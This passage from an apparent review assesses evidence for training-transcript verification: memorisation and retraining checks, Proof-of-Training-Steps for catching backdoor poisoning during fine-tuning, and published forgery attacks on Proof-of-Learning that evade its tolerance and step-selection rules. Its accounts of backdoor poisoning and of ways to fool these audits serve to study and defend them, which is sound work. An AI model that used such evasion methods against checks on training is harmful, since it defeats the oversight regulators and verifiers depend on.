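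The comparison works less well if the declared data already include a lot of code. Code is very different from OpenWebText, which probably explains why 5% was enough to be visible. The GPT-2 experiment tested extra data from the same source as the declared data only at 50%.

The 2023 preprint by Choi and colleagues partly fills this gap with a smaller addition to Pythia 70M's training data. They added 1/32, or about 3%, to the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment, using text from the same source. Retraining distinguished the altered segments from honest ones. Weight movement gave a visible warning for the middle segment, but they do not report one for the first or the last. Retraining was evidently more sensitive than weight movement, the low-compute check meant to show the Verifier where to retrain. A Verifier who relied on that check could miss a segment that retraining would have exposed.

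Choi and colleagues are more cautious in the conference version. In the preprint, they wrote that retraining could detect even small additions of data. In the conference version, they refer instead to significant amounts of added data, or data from a different distribution, and the appendix no longer includes the Pythia 70M test. They don't explain the change.

#### Skipped data

To test the skipped-data bound, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on all of a segment or left out 5%, 50% or 95% of it, then estimated the bound from 1% of the data. The estimate was close to zero when the model trained on the full segment and consistently higher when data was left out, even if only 5% was missing. The choice of percentile for the cut-off made little difference, especially for full segments.

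For segments with 50% missing, the Δ values formed two separate groups, one for documents the model had trained on and one for those it had not. The derivation of the bound assumes such a mixture.

The number of seeds may make this experiment look stronger than it is. Choi and colleagues report computing the bound across 20 random seeds, but these could be 20 samples from one training run, not 20 separate runs. If so, the spread in the results reflects sampling error but not variation between training runs. Choi and colleagues also did not report retraining a segment with missing data; they inferred from the 50% addition test that retraining would produce different weights.

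The bound was too loose to be useful for Pythia 70M, but it was tight for honest training in GPT-2 and in the 410M and 1B Pythia models. Choi and colleagues varied the number of steps between checkpoints for the 1B model. The bound rose as the interval grew, but it was only about 0.05 at 5,000 steps for honest training with a suitable cut-off. On that model, at least, the Prover could save checkpoints less often without making the test useless.

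### Violations that the 2023 tests miss

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol misses small additions of data, so it cannot yet identify copyright violations or the few documents that someone might use to insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off). It also misses changes to the weights that are too small to stand out from normal variation. False statements about the training settings might hide other violations, which Choi and colleagues left for later work.

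They also warn that a combination of deceptions might defeat checks that work against each one separately. They tested added data and skipped data separately, for example, but did not report a test of the two together. The interpolation test is the closest they came to an adaptive test, because it was a response to the check on weight movement, though not to the memorisation test that detected the interpolation.

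An appendix to the paper lists six claims that a Verifier might want to check, and the experiments are much more useful for checking some than others. The skipped-data results are directly relevant to whether a developer used at least a certain amount of data, for instance when it claims to have included safety training. The added-data results are relevant to whether it used more data than it declared, or data from a forbidden source, if the addition was large enough. The joined runs are relevant to whether a model secretly began from another model's weights. The experiments provide very little evidence about the last two claims, which concern individual documents and backdoors.

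### Proof-of-Training-Steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check for backdoors that runs during training. In its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the Prover takes one training step and reports the new weights and the batch of data it used. The Verifier, which already has the weights from before the step, freezes the model's early layers, repeats the step for only the last layer or layers, and compares the result with the Prover's version of those layers. It rejects the step if the distance between them is above a threshold.

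Freezing the early layers should not change the last layer's update in a single step, because the gradient is calculated at the old weights. By the second step, the Prover's early layers have changed and the Verifier's have not, so even honest results begin to diverge. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse when they checked two to four steps at once on a Llama model, and they attribute this to the growing error.

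The experiments used four small models already trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, Falcon 3 with 1 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. They covered only fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training in which a developer adapts an existing model. The data came from two public sets of instructions, 500 examples from one and 400 from the other. Each batch contained 16,384 tokens.

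One kind of simulated backdoor made the model refuse legitimate requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The experimenters varied the share of poisoned examples in a batch from 10% to 100% while the trainer claimed the batch was clean. With 10% poisoned, the refusal trigger worked 56% of the time on Llama, 43% on Falcon, 25% on the larger Qwen model and 16% on the smaller one. These averages are rough, with a spread for Llama of about 31 percentage points in either direction.

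To measure detection, Seddik and colleagues divided the distance between a dishonest trainer's weights and the Verifier's by the same distance for an honest trainer. A ratio of 1 means that the Verifier can't tell the two trainers apart. When the Verifier repeated the training of only the last layer, the ratio rose noticeably at 10% poisoning for Falcon and both Qwen models. For Llama, it didn't rise noticeably until half of the batch was poisoned.

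The Llama result is a serious weakness, because Llama was also the model on which 10% poisoning worked best. Honest repeats probably varied by more than the rounding error that the simple description of the method implies. Otherwise, replacing a tenth of the batch should have been obvious on every model. Repeating up to five more layers improved detection, and Seddik and colleagues report that this made low poisoning rates detectable on Llama too. On Falcon, a few extra layers amounting to 3.7% of the weights made a significant difference.

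In another test, a trainer reported one step but secretly took up to three more on poisoned data. The check detected every case on the smaller Qwen model. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as with a single poisoned step. The share of poisoned examples mattered much less than the number of hidden steps, which suggests the check was mainly detecting the extra training.

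In general, the check can establish only that the reported weights did not come from the declared batch. If a trainer declares a poisoned batch, such as one containing a backdoor, the step will pass, and somebody must inspect the data to find the problem.

The harmful-request condition was also a rather weak test of a hidden backdoor. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 58.9% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 56.5% when it was absent. An auditor could have found this behaviour by asking the model a few questions, without any training records.

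Verifying a training step was up to three times faster than running it, so checking every step would still take at least a third as long as the training itself. The Verifier can reduce this time by checking a random sample of steps, but it may then miss a backdoor inserted between checks. The 2023 tests need far less computation, but they are not designed to find backdoors.

Seddik and colleagues propose setting the threshold from the distances between honest runs, which would let a Verifier choose how many false alarms to tolerate. But they report distance ratios, not a measured false-alarm rate. They also assume the Prover and the Verifier have identical hardware. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, because LoRA does not adjust the layers the Verifier needs to compare. Seddik and colleagues leave larger models, pretraining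 and reinforcement learning for further experiments.

### Independent tests

A brief search found no independent replication of the 2023 experiments. No similar search has covered Proof-of-Training-Steps, so it is unclear whether anyone has repeated that study.

Liu and Sharma came closest to an outside test of the 2023 method when they used it as a baseline for their own system in 2026. They added, removed and substituted training sequences in varying amounts, spread evenly across the run, whereas the 2023 experiments on added data concentrated the extra data in one segment. Liu and Sharma report that their system had higher detection rates and that the 2023 method could not reliably detect added data.

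Liu and Sharma do not explain how they configured the 2023 method, and they present its detection rates only in graphs. Their description of it as a statistical check suggests that they ran the memorisation tests without retraining any segments. In that case, their result agrees with Choi and colleagues' own finding and provides no evidence about the checks on weight movement or retraining. Liu and Sharma also had an interest in showing that their own system was better.

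The direct evidence for the 2023 tests therefore still comes from the group that invented them. It shows that local memorisation occurs in GPT-2 and three Pythia models, and that every simulated violation changed at least one measurement at the amounts tested. The evidence for Proof-of-Training-Steps shows that undeclared poisoned data can shift the last layers of four small models during fine-tuning. On one of these models, the Verifier had to repeat extra layers to detect a small amount of poisoned data.

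## Evidence on other architectures and training procedures

The controlled tests covered the pretraining of four language models with at most 1 billion weights and the fine-tuning of four other small ones. Developers now train models more than a thousand times larger, and they follow pretraining with stages that the 2023 tests left out. Whether the results carry over depends on five conditions:

1. Local memorisation is strong enough to measure in a small sample.
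2. The Verifier can repeat a segment. Honest repeats must end close enough to the reported checkpoint for a false segment to stand out.
3. The Prover knows the data before training starts. Otherwise it can't derive the starting weights and the data order from them.
4. Each example has a meaningful loss, which falls when the model trains on that example.
5. The validation data resemble the training data, so that a gap between the two reflects training and not a difference in the kind of text.

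The quality of the evidence varies widely across kinds of training. A direct test applies one of the checks to that kind of training. An indirect measurement comes from research done for another purpose but bears on one of the conditions. "Untested" means only that Choi and colleagues did not try it, although someone else may have.

### How developers train large open models

Recent technical reports on large open models mostly describe mixtures of experts. Each layer of these models contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has 400 billion weights, with 13 billion active for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has about 100 billion weights, and its developers planned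 to train it on 20 trillion tokens within three months.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a detailed account of its own practice in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its larger model differs from the main 2023 test run in almost every respect:

| | GPT-2 test run | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active per token) |
| Training tokens | 8.8 billion | 33 trillion |
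| Tokens per batch | 0.49 million | Up to 94.4 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Learning rate after warm-up | Falls throughout | Constant for most of the run, then falls to a tenth |
| Later stages | None | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation |

DeepSeek also changed the procedure during pretraining. It lengthened the training sequences in stages, from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million, and switched partway to a less compute-intensive form of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones). When the loss spiked, the training software restored an earlier state and temporarily changed how it routed tokens to experts. An honest developer's transcript would have to record all these changes. The checks for a smooth validation loss and steady movement of the weights could also raise false alarms wherever the procedure changed.

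Choi and colleagues note that the public generator that sets the data order can also produce several epochs or a randomised curriculum, in which the mix of data changes over time. But a curriculum weakens the data-order test, because that test compares a segment's data with data from the whole run. A model that has just begun to train on very long documents will probably improve on all long documents, including those it has not yet seen, so a Prover who trained on one set of long documents and declared another might pass the test. The Verifier would have to compare each segment's data with other data from the same stage of the curriculum.

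### Traces of data order in larger models

The best evidence from larger models comes from research on model theft. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tests whether one language model derives from another. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a set of passages from the original model's training data, then correlates these probabilities with the passages' positions in the training order. Because models retain recent data better, a derived model should assign slightly higher probabilities to later passages.

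The pattern appeared in Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, at sizes from 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The correlations were usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. At a correlation of 0.01, it needs roughly 95,000 to reach a p-value of 0.001.

The traces also persisted through further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first epoch in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although they had to query the model on 256 million tokens to do so. They also tested 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and found strong evidence of the original data order in 25. The other four all had 1.4 billion weights, the smallest size tested.

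During this work, the researchers came across an apparently false statement about a published model's training data. The documentation of one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights states that EleutherAI trained it on the deduplicated Pile, but the order traces match the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The error was presumably a mistake rather than a deception, but it shows that memorisation can expose a wrong claim about a dataset outside a staged experiment.

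This is still only indirect evidence for the 2023 tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for a trend across a whole epoch, whereas a Verifier needs to detect a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints. They also didn't estimate how much of a segment a developer had skipped.

It is also unclear when in a training run the signal is strongest. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model* (2025) tracked which email addresses a model would reproduce at successive points in training. Immediate memorisation was more common early in training than later, and models kept forgetting some addresses throughout. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) resumed Pythia's training from different checkpoints with extra passages inserted, and found that later checkpoints were instead more likely to memorise the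 passages word for word. Choi and colleagues found a weaker signal late in training for their smallest Pythia model but a clear one for the largest.

These results may not conflict, because reproducing a passage word for word is much harder than predicting it slightly better. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a finished model, given the first half of documents from the final slice of its training data, rarely reproduced the other half. A Verifier who looked for verbatim recall would conclude that the model had hardly memorised its most recent data. The 2023 tests measure a much smaller effect, so this finding doesn't count against them.

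### Mixture-of-experts, state-space and image models

None of the groups already mentioned measured local memorisation in a mixture-of-experts model. The effect could be stronger than in an ordinary model, because a passage mainly changes the experts that process it, or weaker, because training on the passage updates only a small share of the weights.

Another part of the DeepSeek-V4 recipe, the Muon optimiser, may weaken the check on weight movement. Muon, which DeepSeek uses for most of the weights, processes each weight matrix as a unit and rescales every update matrix to the same typical size before multiplying it by the learning rate. An unusual batch therefore can't produce an unusually large step in those matrices. Choi and colleagues point out that a Prover can hide undeclared data inside existing batches instead of adding new ones. With Muon, such data might change the direction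 of the steps but have little effect on their length. Extra batches would still add steps, so the weights would probably move further.

The tests have not been tried on state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention. When these models predict text, they have the same kind of loss as other language models, so the calculations would work unchanged, but they may not memorise recent text to the same degree. Choi and colleagues call for studies on more architectures and kinds of data.

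Image models raise more difficulties because developers often train them for many epochs on relatively little data. Choi and colleagues expect that the memorisation tests may need adjusting. After fifty passes through the same images, a model has memorised images from every segment, so one more pass may increase memorisation only slightly. The closest evidence comes from small language models that Kuditipudi and colleagues trained on short stories for up to ten epochs, in a new order each epoch. The finished models retained traces of the data order from many of the epochs, but not all.

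In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the loss also depends on how much random noise the software adds to the image. A Verifier would have to use the same noise at both checkpoints or average over many noise levels. Only the retraining check has direct support for image models, because the original Proof-of-Learning experiments used image classifiers.

### Duplicated and synthetic data

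If a validation document has a near-copy in the segment, training on the segment improves the model on both. This shrinks the gap between declared and validation data and raises the skipped-data bound for an honest Prover. The 2023 experiments on Pythia models don't measure how serious this effect is, because Choi and colleagues deliberately chose versions trained on deduplicated data.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compared duplicated and rare sequences across the Pythia family. Models forgot duplicated sequences because other training data pulled the weights in conflicting directions, which explains why a model needs to see them so often before it can recite them. Local memorisation might therefore fade at different rates for different kinds of text. The email study found that some forgotten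 addresses became extractable again when later training data contained overlapping text, so a model can get better at a document during a segment that doesn't contain it.

Still, duplicates do not completely remove the traces of data order, which Kuditipudi and colleagues detected in Pythia models trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates.

*FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models quickly learned to complete the training documents word for word, but their completion rate on held-out documents stayed near zero. This is a favourable case for synthetic text, because the documents were made for memorisation research. A developer who asks a model to rephrase the same web page twenty times will get many near-copies, some of which may end up in the validation set.

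The choice of comparison text can change the conclusion. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that when the text is already in the prompt, capable models reproduce training passages and matched passages from outside the training data at essentially the same rate. If only the training passages were tested, the models would appear to have memorised them. The 2023 score avoids this mistake by subtracting the average validation loss, but its reliability depends on how closely the validation data match the training data.

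### Repeating a segment of a large run

The retraining check needs hardware as well as reproducible software. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion weights, for about 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 processors. If 144 evenly spaced checkpoints were saved, repeating the training between two consecutive checkpoints would take 12.5 hours on the whole cluster, or 12,800 processor-hours. A Verifier with 128 H200s would need at least four days.

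Using fewer processors also forces the software to divide the work differently, which usually changes the rounding errors. The retraining check allows for small differences, but nobody has published a tolerance for a run of this size.

Developers increasingly remove the noise from training for reasons other than verification. *DASH* (2026) calls deterministic training increasingly standard in industry, although it may reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's method speeds up one of the slow parts, the gradient calculation for attention, by up to 1.28 times. DeepSeek wanted determinism for debugging and tracing the causes of loss spikes, and reports minimal overhead.

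DeepSeek's account also shows that reproducing a training run depends on many details. In a mixture of experts, several processors may write to the same memory in whatever order they finish, so DeepSeek assigned the positions in advance. The software randomly rounds some gradients up or down to reduce communication, and a Verifier would need the random seeds to repeat this. The emergency routing mode chooses experts using weights from some steps earlier, so a Verifier who starts from a checkpoint saved in that mode would also need those older weights or a record of the routing choices.

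Exact repetition on the developer's own cluster doesn't guarantee the same result on the Verifier's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from its linear layers on three generations of Nvidia processors, but only when running a model, not training it. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses bit-for-bit identical training across platforms and across different ways of dividing up the work, which is the case a Verifier would care about most. It uses MXFP4, a format that stores numbers in about 4 bits, so low precision is not in itself a barrier to repeating a segment. The effect of low precision on local memorisation is untested.

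Some developers distribute training over distant sites that work separately for many steps and then average their weights. Verification has not been tested on this kind of training either. Each site's weights would show memorisation of that site's own data, and averaging might dilute it, so a Verifier would probably need checkpoints from before the averaging.

### Differentially private training

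Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Choi and colleagues did not test this kind of training, and they say it is an open question whether local memorisation would survive it.

The definition of differential privacy gives a partial answer. Recall that v is the fraction of validation points below the cut-off and t is the fraction of points below it among those that the Prover used. The privacy guarantee has a strength parameter, ε (unrelated to the retraining tolerance), and a smaller ε means more privacy. If the guarantee covers every saved checkpoint, training on a point can lower its chance of falling below the cut-off by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure:

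t ≥ v ÷ e^ε

For an honest segment, the skipped-data bound λ is t/v, so it can't be expected to fall below 1/e^ε. With strong privacy, such as ε = 1, this floor is 0.37, and the Verifier could never rule out that the Prover had skipped more than a third of the segment, however many points it sampled. Weaker privacy may leave the bound useful, since with ε = 3 the floor is 0.05, which would hardly matter.

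The noise affects the data-order test less, since the test can pool small effects from many examples. Retraining is still possible if the Prover gives the Verifier the random seed for the noise, but anyone with the seed could subtract the noise and undo the protection, so the data would be private from everyone except the Verifier.

### Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and merging

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model on example answers. The data are known in advance and each answer has a loss, so most of the conditions hold. The starting weights are an exception, because they come from pretraining rather than a seed. A Verifier can check that the fine-tuning began from a particular model, but needs a second transcript to establish how the developer made that model.

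Proof-of-Training-Steps has been tested directly on fine-tuning, with the mixed results already described. For memorisation, the evidence is indirect but encouraging. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six sets of facts in succession. The facts were about famous people under made-up names, so the model could not have learned which facts went with which name in pretraining. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names that were not in the classifier's training data. After the model was trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

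Differences in loss did not fully explain the classifier's accuracy, so activations may contain evidence of the training order that the 2023 tests do not use. A Verifier could train such a classifier on part of the data, using the declared order as labels, and see whether it predicts the declared order of the rest. But with real data, the classifier might learn only that one segment contained more code or more French than another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making their six datasets alike.

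Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher writes all the text beforehand, the tests run under the same conditions as in fine-tuning on synthetic data. DeepSeek instead starts by training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. The student then writes its own text and learns to match the specialists' predictions on it, so nobody knows the text in advance. Neither form of distillation is tested.

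Even a complete list of the student's training text would not show what the teachers were trained on. The Prover with the concealed code collection could train a specialist teacher on it, then distil that teacher into the student using harmless-looking prompts, so the Verifier would also need a transcript for every teacher.

Merging means averaging the weights of several models. The interpolated checkpoints that failed the memorisation test in 2023 were undeclared merges, and an honest merge would probably fail it as well. The developer should therefore declare the merge and hand over transcripts for the parent models. If the Verifier has the parent models, it can confirm the merge with simple arithmetic. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that traces of the original data order generally survived in merged models.

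### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the clearest gap in the 2023 protocol. In the version DeepSeek uses for its specialists, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a scoring system grades them. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the improved model writes the next round.

Reinforcement learning breaks the seed rule because the Prover would have to hash the whole dataset before training, but that dataset includes answers that depend on weights training has not yet produced. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning and other online training from their protocol. They also exclude methods that train several models together, such as generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to detect the fakes.

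Without the seed rule, a Prover can again choose data to suit the current weights, here by selecting the next prompts and scores.

The memorisation tests have a separate problem, because training makes poor answers less likely and so raises their loss. If the model writes four answers to a prompt and only one is correct, the memorisation scores of the other three will tend to fall. The data-order test relies on most points from a true segment lying above the median, so it could reject an honest transcript. A revised test could take into account the score each answer received, but Choi and colleagues didn't develop one. There is also no obvious validation set. The nearest equivalent would be answers that the model wrote at the same point in training but never trained on.

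#### Training in instalments

Choi and colleagues let a Prover compute a new seed for each instalment of its data, as long as every instalment has too many possible orderings to search.

Reinforcement learning fits this scheme, with each round of answers as a new dataset, only if the model trains on each round for long enough. The number of answers is not the main obstacle, since even 64 have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. But their order has no effect if the model uses all 64 in a single step, because the software averages their gradients. The data-order test also needs each round to cover at least two segments. A developer could meet these requirements by generating a large stock of answers with a fixed model and training on them for a while, but not by generating fresh answers for every step.

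#### Repeating reinforcement learning exactly

Retraining is more promising. If the software is deterministic, the Verifier can start from a checkpoint, use the declared prompts, scoring system and random seeds, and reproduce the model's answers.

Small numerical differences are especially harmful here, because a single different token can change the rest of an answer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, in which changing the batch size, processor count or processor generation altered accuracy by up to nine percentage points and answer length by thousands of tokens. Developers also tend to use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that two such programs can assign noticeably different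 probabilities to the same text.

*Detent* (2026) traces part of this to how software selects its calculation routines. A model generates text one token at a time, but in training it processes a whole text at once. The software selects routines to suit the size of the current batch, so the same request can give different results depending on what else the machine is doing. Fixing the order of addition inside each routine doesn't help if the software switches to another routine.

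According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the teams behind two open software projects, SGLang and slime, achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The slowdown from making a model's answers reproducible fell from about 62% in an early version to about 34% in theirs.

Exact repetition would let a Verifier check faithfulness one segment at a time. It wouldn't restore the seed rule or the low-compute tests that the Verifier uses to decide where to look, so the Verifier would have to choose segments at random or repeat many of them. Exact repetition also requires repeatable scoring. Scores from people, or from tasks that use live websites, can only be recorded, so the Verifier would need another reason to trust the record.

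### The evidence for each procedure

| Kind of training | Main condition in doubt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (ordinary) language models up to 1 billion weights | Memorisation late in training | Direct test |
| Dense models up to 12 billion weights | Memorisation between checkpoints | Indirect measurement (Kuditipudi and colleagues) |
| Larger dense models | Memorisation | Untested |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Memorisation; repeatability | Untested for memorisation; indirect for repeatability (*DeepSeek-V4*) |
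| State-space models | Memorisation | Untested |
| Image and diffusion models, many epochs | Memorisation; meaningful loss | Direct test of retraining on image classifiers; otherwise untested |
| Duplicated data | Match with validation data | Indirect measurement (Eichin and colleagues) |
| Synthetic data | Match with validation data | Indirect measurement (*FictionalQA*) |
| Low-precision training | Repeatability | Indirect measurement (*CertiSum*) |
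| Training on one large cluster | Repeatability | Indirect measurement (*DASH*) |
| Separate sites that average their weights | Memorisation; repeatability | Untested |
| Differentially private training | Memorisation | Untested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Origin of the starting weights | Direct test of Proof-of-Training-Steps; indirect for memorisation (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) |
| Distillation | Data known in advance | Untested |
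| Merging | Memorisation | Direct test, but as a deception |
| Reinforcement learning | All five | Excluded from the 2023 protocol; indirect for repeatability (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*) |

### The argument from scale

Choi and colleagues were encouraged that local memorisation became clearer as the Pythia models grew from 70 million to 1 billion weights. If the trend continued, the tests would work best on the largest models, which matter most to regulators.

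Applying the Pythia comparison to DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a long extrapolation. The comparison covers a 14-fold increase in size, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 1,600 times larger than the biggest Pythia model in it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is even larger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The gap between the Pythia models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller if only active weights count, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion for each token, but no one knows whether total or active weights matter for memorisation.

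The Pythia models differ mainly in size, but developers of larger models also change other parts of the training recipe. DeepSeek's largest batches contain 192 times as many tokens as those in the GPT-2 run. Each step averages the gradients over the batch, so a single passage influences it correspondingly less. DeepSeek's peak learning rate is also a third as high, which should weaken the signal further. But DeepSeek keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, which may postpone the late decline that affected the smallest Pythia model.

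The amount of training data per weight might matter more than model size. Pythia 70M trained on roughly 4,300 tokens per weight, Pythia 1B on 300 and GPT-2 on 71. Of these three models, only Pythia 70M had a skipped-data bound too loose to be useful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per weight, which looks very favourable, or 670 per active weight, which is between the figures for the two Pythia models. The existing experiments can't separate the effect of data per weight from the effect of size.

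Larger runs clearly help the Verifier in one way, because their segments contain more data. A thousand of DeepSeek's largest batches hold about 94 billion tokens, so a 1% sample would contain 192 times as many passages as one from the GPT-2 run, and the sampling error would be about 14 times smaller. The smaller error could make the data-order test work even if each passage left a much fainter trace, just as Kuditipudi and colleagues got decisive results from tiny correlations. But it would not help the skipped-data bound if the model barely memorises its recent data, because the bound for an honest segment would stay at a useless value close to 1, however precisely it was measured.

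## What happened when Proof-of-Learning was attacked

Most experiments described so far tested a check against deceptions chosen by its inventors. Proof-of-Learning, the older scheme from which the 2023 protocol takes its retraining check, has faced tougher tests. An outside group published attacks on it in 2021. In 2022 the inventors reported that those attacks worked only under some settings, then published stronger attacks of their own.

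### The claim and the evidence for it

Jia and colleagues wanted forgery never to cost less than training. With C_T for the cost of honest training and C_A for the cost of any forgery strategy, they required

E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

where E denotes an average over random choices. Their abstract says that their analyses and experiments show this. The body of the paper supports something narrower.

Jia and colleagues considered two ways to forge a record: working backwards from the final weights, or forwards towards them. Each step backwards needs at least one gradient calculation, so reversing a run step by step takes at least as much computation as training. A forger might still save computation by taking fewer, larger steps. They tried this over 50 steps on a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 35 repeats, and the errors soon grew too large. They knew of no way to prove that every such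 attempt must fail, so they stated this as a conjecture, limited to one family of numerical methods.

For the forward route, Jia and colleagues joined two genuine runs into one record. The jump at the join was far larger than any honest step, so a Verifier who repeated only the largest step in each epoch would find it. A Verifier who repeated the same number of randomly chosen steps would find it about once in 390 attempts. Jia and colleagues conceded that a forger who knew how many steps the Verifier repeats could evade the largest-step rule. They suggested repeating more steps, adding randomly chosen ones or checking the accuracy of the intermediate models.

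A claim about every possible forgery was therefore supported only by a conjecture and some failed forgery attempts by the scheme's designers, and it had one admitted gap.

### The first counterexamples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they had made false records that passed the checks and took less time to produce than honest training. They did this by adapting the mathematics used to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make a mistake.

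The attack experiments used the same two image classifiers as Jia and colleagues, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. ResNet-20 was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in 10 classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A third classifier was tested on ten classes of larger images. Every experiment was repeated five times.

Their first variant failed. On CIFAR-10 it took about as long as honest training, and its reproduction error was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest record. These errors are fractions of the distance between two independently trained models. The other two variants took less time than honest training and gave smaller errors than honest records did. They still worked on CIFAR-10 when the forger's images did not overlap with the owner's, and when the forger had slower hardware.

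Zhang and colleagues had refuted the assumption that a record within the tolerance must have come from training. One successful attack was enough because the original claim covered all strategies. At least under the settings they used, Proof-of-Learning could no longer guarantee that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training. The attack still had limits. On CIFAR-100, one of the working variants passed with less computation than training only when the false record contained between about 1,300 and 1,700 steps, compared with 78,000 in the honest run.

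They discussed two remedies. The Verifier could use a tighter tolerance late in training, when honest errors are smaller, but they thought a forger could adapt to that. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would work, but they called its overhead overwhelming.

### The attempt to reproduce them

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Its eight authors include all seven inventors of the scheme. They agreed that the scheme was insecure but disputed the evidence.

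Fang and colleagues could not get the first variant to work either. The second worked only under settings that favoured the forger. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had set checkpoints 100 steps apart and allowed the model to differ by 10%. When Fang and colleagues reduced both settings by a factor of ten, the attack failed. They argued that the Verifier should choose these settings, so it could block the attack by demanding more frequent checkpoints.

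The criticism is fair but incomplete. The disputed interval of 100 steps between checkpoints is stricter than the one Jia and colleagues had presented as good enough in the original paper, which was one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. Shortening the interval to 10 steps would also make an honest Prover save 7,800 checkpoints instead of 780 for the same run. The GPT-2 run in the 2023 experiments had 1,000 steps between checkpoints.

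Fang and colleagues also objected that the earlier forger knew the Verifier's tolerance. Their own threat model gives the forger the same knowledge.

After the replication, it was reasonable to conclude that the retraining check could be fooled at some settings, but that stricter settings would stop this particular attack. A reader who knew only the 2021 attack might have concluded that the check was useless. The replication did not re-establish the claim about all forgeries.

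### Counterexamples that held across settings

Fang and colleagues then reported two attacks of their own, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with five repetitions.

The first attack exploited the fixed tolerance. It passed even when the Verifier repeated every step, required no training and was more than 40 times faster than the earlier attack. It succeeded because of the form of the rule, so changing the value of the tolerance would not stop it. A Verifier who lowered the tolerance far enough to catch the false steps might also reject honest ones. After this attack, the defence could no longer rely on a single tolerance for all steps.

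The second attack exploited the rule of repeating only the largest steps. When the Verifier repeated five steps per epoch, the forger could always steer it towards five valid ones. The attack depends on the forger knowing how many steps the Verifier will repeat, and a Verifier who repeated more than expected would catch it. Jia and colleagues had already conceded that such an attack might be possible, and the new experiment showed that it was. The Verifier therefore could not rely on the largest-step rule to save compute.

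### The three assumptions

Fang and colleagues traced these failures to two of the three assumptions on which the scheme depends:

1. **Reproducibility.** There is a small bound on the difference between an honest step and a repeat of it.
2. **Representativeness.** The Verifier can check fewer than all the steps and still conclude that the whole record is valid.
3. **No cheap route.** Knowing the final weights and the data does not help anyone produce a valid record at a lower average cost than honest training.

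Both attacks on the tolerance exploited the first assumption, and the attack on step selection exploited the second. Nobody in this exchange refuted the third assumption for deep networks.

#### A best tolerance exists, but nobody can construct it

Suppose that the Verifier repeats one honest step many times. Noise makes each repeat move the weights by a slightly different amount g, scattered around an average ḡ. Let p(r) be the probability that a repeat lands within distance r of the average:

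p(r) = Pr(‖g − ḡ‖ ≤ r)

If the noise is continuous, each individual result has probability zero, so p(0) = 0. As r grows, p(r) rises towards 1 without jumps, so it equals 0.99 at some r. The smallest such r is the tightest tolerance that accepts 99% of honest repeats. The same argument works for any acceptance rate below 100%.

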